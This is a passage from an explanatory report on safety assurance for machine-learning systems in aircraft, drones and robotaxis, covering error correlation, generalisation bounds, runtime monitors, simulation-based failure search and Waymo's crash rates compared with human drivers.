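Suppose that the first network finds the runway in 99% of images. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so the camera takes 540 images and the network misses five or six of them on average. Suppose also that the tracking software can bridge short gaps but loses the runway after five misses in a row. How often this happens depends on how the misses are spread:

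| Pattern of misses | Approaches in which the system loses the runway |
|---|---|
| Each miss is independent of the others | About 1 in 19 million |
| Misses come in three-second spells of 18 images | About 1 in 4 |
| All the misses fall in a few approaches, where the network sees nothing | 1 in 100 |

The detection rate is 99% in all three rows. In the first row, the chance of five misses in a row starting at any given image is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and there are 536 places where such a run could start. In the second row, the 5.4 missed images per approach fall into an average of 0.3 spells of misses, so roughly a quarter of approaches contain at least one spell.

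Successive images show nearly the same scene, so a low sun or a confusing road that causes an error in one image will probably cause another in the next, a sixth of a second later. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this for the second network and found that its errors stayed correlated for about three seconds.

Their calculation for the tracker nevertheless assumed that misses were independent from one image to the next. With a 10% miss rate over five minutes, they put the chance of losing the runway at 1.6% if the tracker tolerates five misses in a row, and at about one in six million if it tolerates ten. If misses came in runs of 18, the longer tolerance would hardly help. The team acknowledged that a complete assessment would have to include the correlations between images.

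### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new images than on the ones its developers have examined. It has the form

P(|E_new − E_seen| < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_seen is the average error on the examined images, and E_new is the average error over every image the domain could produce. The gap between them is less than ε unless the examined images were an unlucky sample, and the probability of that is at most δ. With ε at one percentage point and δ at one in a million, developers whose network errs on 2% of the examined images can be very confident that it errs on less than 3% of new ones.

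One way to calculate ε uses the training images and the complexity of the network. A network with many parameters could memorise its examples, and the bound has to allow for that. Daedalean's second network consists of four copies with about 2.25 million parameters each, roughly ten times the number of labelled images. For networks like this, the classical formulas often give a gap larger than the largest possible error. A guarantee that the error rate is below 300%, for example, is useless because it holds for every network. Newer methods do better, but Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that could guarantee an accuracy of only about 5% for an image classifier that scored 65% in testing.

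The other way uses separate test images. The size of the network then doesn't matter, and ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrated this with a million images, which would require 46 hours of filmed approaches and six weeks' work by 20 annotators. They had only about 12,000 images, and assumed that a million would have given the same average errors. With 12,000, ε would be about nine times as large.

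The calculation also left out one runway because the network's errors there were biased. That is reasonable in an illustration of the method, but the resulting bound doesn't cover other runways where the network is biased, which is the case a pilot would worry about.

The formula also requires independent images. If errors persist for three seconds, a million images carry about as much information as 55,000 independent ones. For performance at new airports, the number of airports matters more than the number of images, and Daedalean had 14.

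### A network trained in the afternoon and tested at night

Any such bound holds only while the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when the mix differs. Its example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, using existing networks that estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading from simulated images of one runway.

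Each network learned from about 45,000 images taken in one kind of light, except for the last, which learned from all of them. The figures are squared errors, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
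| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

All the tests used the same runway, aircraft and camera. The network trained only on afternoon images had a squared error 21 times as high at night as in the afternoon. A developer who tested it only in the morning and under cloud would have missed this and judged it robust. Training on all four conditions greatly reduced the error, but at night it was still more than four times as high as in any daytime condition.

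The proposed aircraft has three cameras, each with its own network, but if all three networks learned from the same images, nightfall would make them all perform worse at the same time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in flight

A runtime monitor checks whether an image resembles those for which the tests are valid. The simplest monitors measure brightness, contrast and sharpness, and would probably detect an image that was taken at night or is badly blurred. Others use a rough GPS position to check that the aircraft is within the domain.

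Daedalean's more elaborate monitor used the four copies of its second network, which started training from different random values. It combined the uncertainty in their outputs with their disagreement, and rejected an image if the total was too high. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on ordinary runway images mixed with crops that the first network had mistaken for runways. At the chosen threshold, the monitor accepted 96.4% of the real runways, and 98.6% of the images it accepted showed real runways. Most of the real runways it rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see.

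The monitor was not ready for the Florida flights. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version easily recognises the situation in which the system gave wrong guidance, and would have withheld that guidance.

False runways are a fairly easy test, though. A real but unfamiliar runway looks much more like the training images, and the network's uncertainty estimates for such runways were far too low. The four copies share one design and one set of training data, so they can also agree on a wrong answer. No image monitor can detect an error that isn't in the image. In Florida, the database had a plausible but wrong width for one runway, so the system misjudged its distance and height while the image looked normal. The false lidar readings in Amazon's drones were also plausible.

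### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications, accepted ways to comply, and guidance. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the consultation lasts three months and that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to complete the work.

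The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 or ED-324, for developing aircraft equipment that uses machine learning and getting it approved. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The first version will cover only networks that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, according to The Air Current. Daedalean's network would qualify. For June 2027, EUROCAE planned a separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

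In the United States, the basic method is still an open question in research for the FAA. Paul and colleagues warn that existing standards may not be adequate for machine learning. They say the FAA and NASA are considering an alternative in which the developer argues that the specified behaviour is what users need, that the product behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another FAA report, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

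### Whether a network needs an independent monitor

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that learning assurance can give guarantees about a network's performance, as established methods do for ordinary software. They treat the network as a noisy sensor. Engineers who know the size and frequency of its errors can design the rest of the system to tolerate them.

This is difficult because it takes so much data. A million independent images without a dangerous error would show, by the 3/n rule, that such errors occur in fewer than three images per million. At six images a second, that limit still allows one dangerous error every 15 hours of approach. The filter would absorb many single errors, but this is far more often than the one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours that the FAA allows on large aircraft.

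The alternative is to add a monitor that does not depend on machine learning. The FAA report on safety-critical systems examines this approach, called run-time assurance, in which a simpler backup takes over if the monitor detects that the learned component is outside safe limits. For example, conventional software could compare the network's position estimate with GPS and make the aircraft climb away if the two disagree. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance in one landing in 10,000, and the monitor misses one such case in 1,000. Together they fail once in ten million landings. Showing that rate directly would take 30 million landings without a failure, but showing the network's own rate takes only 30,000, and engineers can test the monitor separately by feeding it false positions. This calculation holds only if the two fail independently, which is plausible here because glare does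 not affect GPS.

However, Daedalean's system is meant partly for use when GPS is unavailable, and this monitor cannot make its comparison then. The problem is general. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that manufacturers want machine learning for tasks such as seeing in poor visibility because conventional engineering cannot readily do them.

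Daedalean's display draws the estimated runway edges over the camera picture, so a pilot in clear daylight can see when the edges are in the wrong place and ignore the guidance. For that use, learning assurance plus an attentive pilot is a reasonable basis for approval. For an aircraft that lands itself, the published evidence is too limited to justify relying on the network alone, so the case for an independent monitor is stronger. EASA's guidance on machine learning allows for both views, since it has a separate chapter on mitigating the risks that remain.

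A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. During an approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again, but after touchdown it may not have that option. Paul and colleagues class both wrong steering guidance and the loss of guidance as catastrophic there, so the aircraft would need a second way to steer if the monitor switched the network off.

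## Simulation searches for rare failures

A driverless car may complete hundreds of thousands of ordinary trips before a combination of events makes it crash. Simulation lets engineers create such combinations without hurting anyone. Adaptive stress testing searched for the most likely collisions involving ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, but it could not estimate how often they would happen. Importance sampling, a statistical method, can estimate that frequency if engineers know how common each dangerous situation is in real traffic.

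### Importance sampling

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in front of a driverless car on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes on one in 100 of those trips and never otherwise. Its crash rate is one per million trips, so engineers who simulate ordinary traffic will have to run about a million trips for each crash they see.

Engineers can instead make a car cut in on half of all simulated trips. In 10,000 trips there will be 5,000 cut-ins and about 50 crashes. That is one crash in 200 trips, far above the real rate. To correct for this, they multiply each crash by a weight, the real probability of a cut-in divided by its probability in the simulation. The real probability is 0.0001 and the simulated one is 0.5, so the weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and the 50 crashes count as 0.01 of a crash. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of one crash per million trips.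 Simulating ordinary traffic would take about 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

The general formula is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(crash | xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of simulated trips, and xᵢ is everything the other vehicles do on trip i. The probability of xᵢ is p in real traffic and q in the simulation. P(crash | xᵢ) is the chance that the car crashes in that situation. Engineers usually set it to 1 if the simulated trip ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't.

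The formula works only if q is above zero for every situation that could cause a real crash. Suppose the car also hits a fallen branch once in 100,000 trips, so that its true crash rate is 11 per million. If the simulator contains no branches, the estimate stays at one per million, no matter how many trips the engineers simulate. The values of p must also be right. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the engineers believe, the real crash rate is twice the estimate.

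### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied this method to whole drives through traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). This is much harder than the example above, because every surrounding car can brake, accelerate or change lanes ten times a second. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios p/q for all these choices. If the simulator changed the probabilities of most choices, the weights would vary so much that a few drives would largely determine the estimate.

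Feng and colleagues therefore let nearly all the cars behave as they do in recorded traffic, which keeps those ratios at 1. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning. Most moments of driving are harmless and contain no information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

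The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. The driverless car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, and about once in 310 drives in the trained traffic. After the team weighted the crashes, the two rates matched, as did the mix of crash types and impact speeds.

To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, ordinary simulation needs about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 drives, which would include roughly 290 crashes. It needs more crashes for the same precision because they are weighted unequally, so a few with large weights can shift the estimate.

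| Setting | Drives needed in ordinary traffic | Drives needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
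| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the last two rows, the team tested a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on physical tracks in augmented reality. A computer tracked the car's position and surrounded it with virtual vehicles, and the car and the virtual vehicles reacted to each other. Hitting a virtual vehicle causes no damage, so the team could use a real car and still provoke crashes.

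The highway simulation provides the best evidence that the method is accurate, because the team also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic as a check. At the measured rate, those drives would include only about 37 crashes, so the check is uncertain by more than a quarter and could miss a bias smaller than that. The track tests had no such check because driving a real car through 25 million tests is not feasible.

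Training can also make simulated crashes more frequent, as intended, but still produce too low an estimate of the crash rate. This happened in one variant where the network learned from drives that its own latest version had generated.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates equal, on average, the results from ordinary simulated traffic. They built this traffic from recorded driving and assume that it represents the real world. It covers other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. The track tests added real brakes, steering and computing delays, but the other cars were virtual, so the tests could not measure how often the car's sensors would miss a real one.

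### Obstacles that make a drone crash

Drone researchers often have no model of ordinary traffic, so they search for failures without weighting them by likelihood. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) built a tool for this, Surrealist, described in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Surrealist tests PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, together with software that detects obstacles with cameras and steers around them. A companion program, Aerialist, sets up and runs each simulated flight and collects its log.

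Surrealist first recreates a real flight in simulation, then changes the surroundings to make the flight more dangerous. To test the second step, Khatiri and colleagues used a simulated mission in which the drone flew around a box the size of a small building and stayed at least 3.4 metres from it. They added a second box of the same size, far enough away not to affect the flight. The search then worked as follows:

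1. Move the second box a few metres in one direction, and then in the opposite direction.
2. Simulate each layout ten times, because the drone does not fly the same path every time.
3. Keep the layout in which the drone came closest to the boxes.
4. Repeat with larger steps while the results keep improving, and with smaller ones when they stop.

The team repeated the search ten times and each time found a layout in which the drone could crash. On average, the drone hit a box in 25% of the simulations of these worst layouts and came within 1.5 metres, the safety limit, in 84%. The doctoral dissertation *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) attributes this to a hidden bug that makes the drone hesitate between routes. When the boxes stood closer together, the drone always flew around the same side and was in no danger. An engineer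 who tried only a few layouts by hand could easily miss the dangerous spacing.

### The drone testing competitions

Since 2024, researchers have competed to build the best search tool for this autopilot. The organisers give each tool a flight plan, and the tool places boxes along the route to make the drone crash or fly too close to them. The rules in Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues' *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* require that a safe route exist, so a tool can't win by blocking every path.

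A simulated flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 25 centimetres of a box, 2 points if it comes within a metre and 1 point if it comes within 1.5 metres. The score for a test is

10 × average points ÷ (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes).

A two-minute flight that always ends in a crash scores 6.25 with two boxes but 2.8 with three. The formula gives simpler layouts higher scores, and they are also easier to recreate in a field.

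ICST's 2026 *UAV Testing Competition* invited tools that generate tests in which a simulated drone crashes or strays far from its planned path. Entrants could compete at either the ICST conference or the SBFT workshop, which ranked them separately. Each tool could run 100 simulations per mission and submit up to 20 tests for scoring. Half of the ranking depended on how dangerous the tests were, and a quarter each on how varied the layouts and the drone's flight paths were.

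Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the scores for three of the missions in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* and added a tool of their own, which had not been an entrant:

| Tool | Tests confirmed as dangerous (at most 60) | Variety of layouts | Variety of flight paths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Shrinah and colleagues' tool | 58 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
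| TLQD | 21 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Surrealist, the organisers' baseline | 21 | 4th | 3rd | 4th |

Shrinah and colleagues' tool produced the largest number of dangerous tests, and its box layouts varied the most, but the drone flew similar paths in many of the tests. Similar flights may all expose the same fault, in which case 58 dangerous tests would be less useful to PX4's developers than 21 that expose several faults. The competition does not count separate faults, but the variety scores are a rough substitute for such a count.

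### Why these searches give no failure rate

The 25% crash rate in the Surrealist experiment comes from layouts that the tool selected because the drone flew badly in them. To estimate a crash rate for real flights, an analyst would need to know how often drones encounter two buildings at that spacing, which the search does not measure. If this happens on one flight in a million, the weakness would cause one crash per 4 million flights, compared with one per 4,000 if it happens on one flight in a thousand.

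The share of dangerous tests also depends on how the tool searches. When Shrinah and colleagues generated layouts at random within certain rules, about 10% (265 of 2,716) were dangerous. They then trained a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come to the boxes, and simulated only the most promising layouts. About 42% of those simulations (375 of 900) were dangerous. The autopilot was the same, though the missions were different, and the network's main purpose was to raise this share. The random generator deliberately gave unusual layouts as much weight as common ones, so even the 10% does not measure how often dangerous layouts would occur naturally.

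A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. In the 2024 competition, Surrealist scored zero on three of the six missions, yet other tools found failures in all three. Someone who used only Surrealist could have concluded that the autopilot handled those missions well.

Search results are more useful for comparing two versions of the same software. ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes four-legged inspection robots, adapted Surrealist and Aerialist to test how its robots avoid obstacles. MazraehKhatiri reports that an experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of the missions in a set of difficult tests, and an improved program completed 71.2% of the same missions. Eight of the company's engineers said in a survey that the tools found weaknesses that manual testing had missed.

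Such comparisons can still unfairly favor the newer program if the search looked for layouts that defeat the older one, because nobody has yet searched for the newer program's weak points. Running a new search against each version would reduce this problem.

### When a simulated result carries over

All these results describe simulated machines, except those from the car on the Michigan tracks. The difference between what happens in a simulation and in the real world is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, points out that an experiment can be partly simulated and partly real, like the test of the Lincoln among virtual cars. The gap can therefore lie in one part of a test, such as the sensors, while the rest is realistic.

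The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same test in both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used the same road layouts and obstacle positions in four settings: pure simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulator, mixed reality and the real world. It compared how the vehicle moved, what it perceived and how it behaved overall. If the gap shrinks when a real vehicle replaces the simulated one, for example, the vehicle model probably caused part of it.

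Matching a simulation to the real world is difficult even for a single test. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a real car running the Apollo driving software on a test track. The researchers recorded the track conditions and fed them back into the simulator, which ideally would have reproduced the same drive. They ran each simulation five times to see how much the results varied under the same conditions. The simulated and real paths overlapped considerably, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. Apollo also would not start from the real car's exact position in the simulator, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly.

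Khatiri and colleagues measured how closely a simulation could reproduce a real drone flight around a cargo container in an empty car park. Surrealist moved, turned and resized a simulated box to bring the simulated path closer to the recorded one. They compared the paths using the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when each point on one is paired with a suitable point on the other. Starting from two different box positions, the search reduced this distance from 6.9 and 2.3 metres to about 1.1 metres in both cases. By a related measure, the simulated and recorded paths were about as close to each other as repeated simulations of one flight.

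This shows that the simulator can reproduce a real flight, but not that it can predict one. The search could change the box until the paths agreed, and the final boxes differed between runs. A stricter test would be to simulate a box with the container's true size and position and check whether the drone took the same path. The remaining error also matters for safety. If the real path can differ from the simulated one by 1.1 metres, a drone that passes an obstacle at two metres in simulation could pass it at 0.9 metres in the field, well inside the 1.5-metre limit.

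For a safety decision, engineers need to know whether the same tests fail in both worlds. Suppose they run 100 tests in simulation and again on a range:

| | Fails on the range | Passes on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 3 | 77 |

Of the 20 simulated failures, 12 are real, so developers looking for faults would find this simulator useful and could discard the eight false alarms after a field test. But the simulator missed three of the 15 real failures, and a regulator who relied on it alone would not know about them.

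*Mind the Gap!* (2021) made this kind of comparison with a small physical car and its digital twin, a simulated copy. It identified test conditions in which physical testing was unnecessary, either because the simulated and physical results were the same or because the car's uncertainty in the simulator helped to predict what the physical car would do. That is good evidence for skipping some repeat tests of that car, but a delivery drone in gusty wind would need its own comparison.

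### Learned simulators

In a conventional simulator, engineers write the equations of motion and build the scenery. Some developers of driverless cars and robots now also use learned simulators, often called world models. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a machine's sensors will register next if the machine takes a given action. It can produce realistic trees, shadows and traffic without anyone having to model them by hand.

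A model can produce realistic pictures and still predict the consequences of an action incorrectly. If a drone turns towards a wall, for instance, the model must show the wall getting closer at the right speed. Developers can check this by comparing the model's predictions with recordings they kept out of the training data, or by running the same tests with the real machine.

Shrinah and colleagues' small network is much simpler than a world model, since it predicts only the drone's closest distance to the boxes, but its errors show how accuracy can fall in unfamiliar conditions. Its typical error was 0.50 metres on new layouts for the mission it was trained on, and 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the three competition missions. The error was largest on the mission whose route crossed the obstacle area three times, whereas the training route crossed it only once.

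An error of 1.46 metres would be too large for the network to serve as the final check on a 1.5-metre safety limit. It still worked as a filter, because the full simulator checked every layout the network selected. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) uses a similar arrangement, but replaces the neural network with a simplified simulator that selects promising tests and runs about ten times faster than the full one.

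A harder problem arises when a learned simulator is trained on the same recordings as the system it tests. Suppose a company trains both its drone's obstacle detector and its simulator on video of past deliveries that shows hardly any overhead cables. The detector may fail to notice cables, and the simulator may rarely generate them. The drone could then complete thousands of simulated deliveries safely and still hit a cable on a real one. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because it can only reweight situations that the simulator produces.

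Crashes are rare in such recordings too, so the world model has few examples of the moments just before and after an impact, where a search for failures will spend most of its time. The search may then find errors in the world model instead of faults in the drone. Developers can detect these false alarms by repeating the worst cases in a conventional simulator or on a test range. To find failures that the world model misses, they need evidence from outside its training data, such as accident reports or flights on a range where they have hung cables as obstacles.

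## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. It must also report their crashes to the US government. Researchers can therefore compare the cars' crash rate in real traffic with that of human drivers.

In 2016, before such data existed, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles driverless cars would need to travel to be compared with human drivers. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years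 to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the rate for the cars, the number of miles needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

At 95% confidence, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in death rates would take about 11 billion miles if the cars were 20% safer than people, and about 1.1 billion if they were 50% safer. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate.

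Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has instead accumulated its miles while running a taxi service.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta on its safety hub, a web page of crash statistics. Waymo (2026) announced these figures on 24 September, and they were still the latest in late November.

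| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

According to the hub's summary, Waymo had 94.82% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482), and Waymo had three. The figures for each city indicate that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

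Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If Waymo drove the same distance many times, an average of anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 serious crashes would be compatible with seeing three this time. Those averages are between 85% and 99% lower than 58.

The reduction has also grown with each release this year. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% over 170 million miles. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 94% for the June release. Both figures, like the latest one, imply three serious crashes, so Waymo has added about 100 million miles since the March release without adding a serious crash to its count. That may reflect better driving, but at the earlier crash rate there was about a one-in-six chance of no serious crashes over that distance. The data are also delayed, because Waymo counts a crash as serious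 only when a police report confirms it and lists the case as unknown until it gets the report.

### How Waymo matches its crashes with human ones

The crash data come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. At first the order covered almost any contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

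Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes than Waymo does. About half of all crashes in the United States, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Comparing raw counts would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for automated vehicles to bring it closer to the one for human drivers.

Waymo's answer to this problem appears in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles. The hub applies the same method to newer data:

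1. Take the crashes in which something touched a driverless Waymo car in traffic. Leave out cars parked in legal spaces, because police data don't count parked cars as vehicles in a crash.
2. Sort them by outcome, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. People are more likely to report these crashes than minor scrapes.
3. Calculate the human rate from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Include only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
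4. Adjust the human rate to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
5. For injury crashes, add an allowance for those that people do not report.

The fourth step can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the city average is 2.8. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives three-fifths of its miles downtown should be 4.4.

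Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the fifth step multiplies the recorded number for human drivers by 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate is national and may not fit each city. It does not apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

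Both rates count vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. The United States as a whole had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles involved in crashes for every million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they should.

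The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all their injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 169.

### Independent recounts

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed Waymo's minor crashes from the comparison instead of adding unreported human ones. They read company descriptions of 977 crashes reported across all driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, ignoring damage to expensive sensors.

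After excluding incidents such as those on private land or with a person driving, 736 crashes remained, of which 159 were possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Two of the three researchers had previously helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, but the researchers made their own judgements about each crash and set their own human benchmark.

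The rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Much of the gap between this and Waymo's San Francisco results comes from the benchmark, as the rates of injury crashes per million miles show:

| City | Waymo's rate through June 2026 | Waymo's benchmark without the 32% correction | IIHS human rate | Waymo's reduction against the IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
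| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 58% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 50% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 47% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 63% |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks are almost the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo's benchmark is therefore closer to the conditions its cars face, but an error in the weighting would greatly affect the result.

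The last column is deliberately harsh on Waymo. It includes Waymo's minor injuries but doesn't adjust the human rate for similar injuries, which people often don't report. Waymo's rate is still about half the human rate or lower in every city. This is strong evidence that its cars are in fewer injury crashes on these streets, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it could include every company that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another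 vehicle ran into them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers. Safer driving could explain this pattern, but so could abrupt braking that causes other cars to hit them. IIHS's rates favour the first explanation, since other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the number of deaths settles little

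Driving more than four million miles a week, Waymo passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July 2026. That distance is enough only if nobody died, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through 2024. Waymo includes deaths among its serious crashes, so at most three of its confirmed crashes were fatal. The count would miss a fatal crash if Waymo had not yet obtained the police report.

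RAND's national death rate is also a poor match for taxis on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, without freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chances of so few fatal crashes would be:

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Chance of this number or fewer at the human rate |
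|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

By the usual 5% standard, Waymo could show that its fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had two. A single crash could therefore reverse the conclusion, which makes it too weak to rely on, particularly since all crashes count regardless of who caused them. By RAND's formula, Waymo would need about 560 million miles to have a good chance of showing that its fatal crash rate is half the human rate. At four million miles a week, it would reach that total in late 2027.

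Waymo says it will report on fatal crashes separately once its cars have driven enough miles. For now, it cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is relevant evidence, but it covers only crashes that people have had, and a driverless car might make mistakes that a human driver wouldn't.

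### Objections to the comparison

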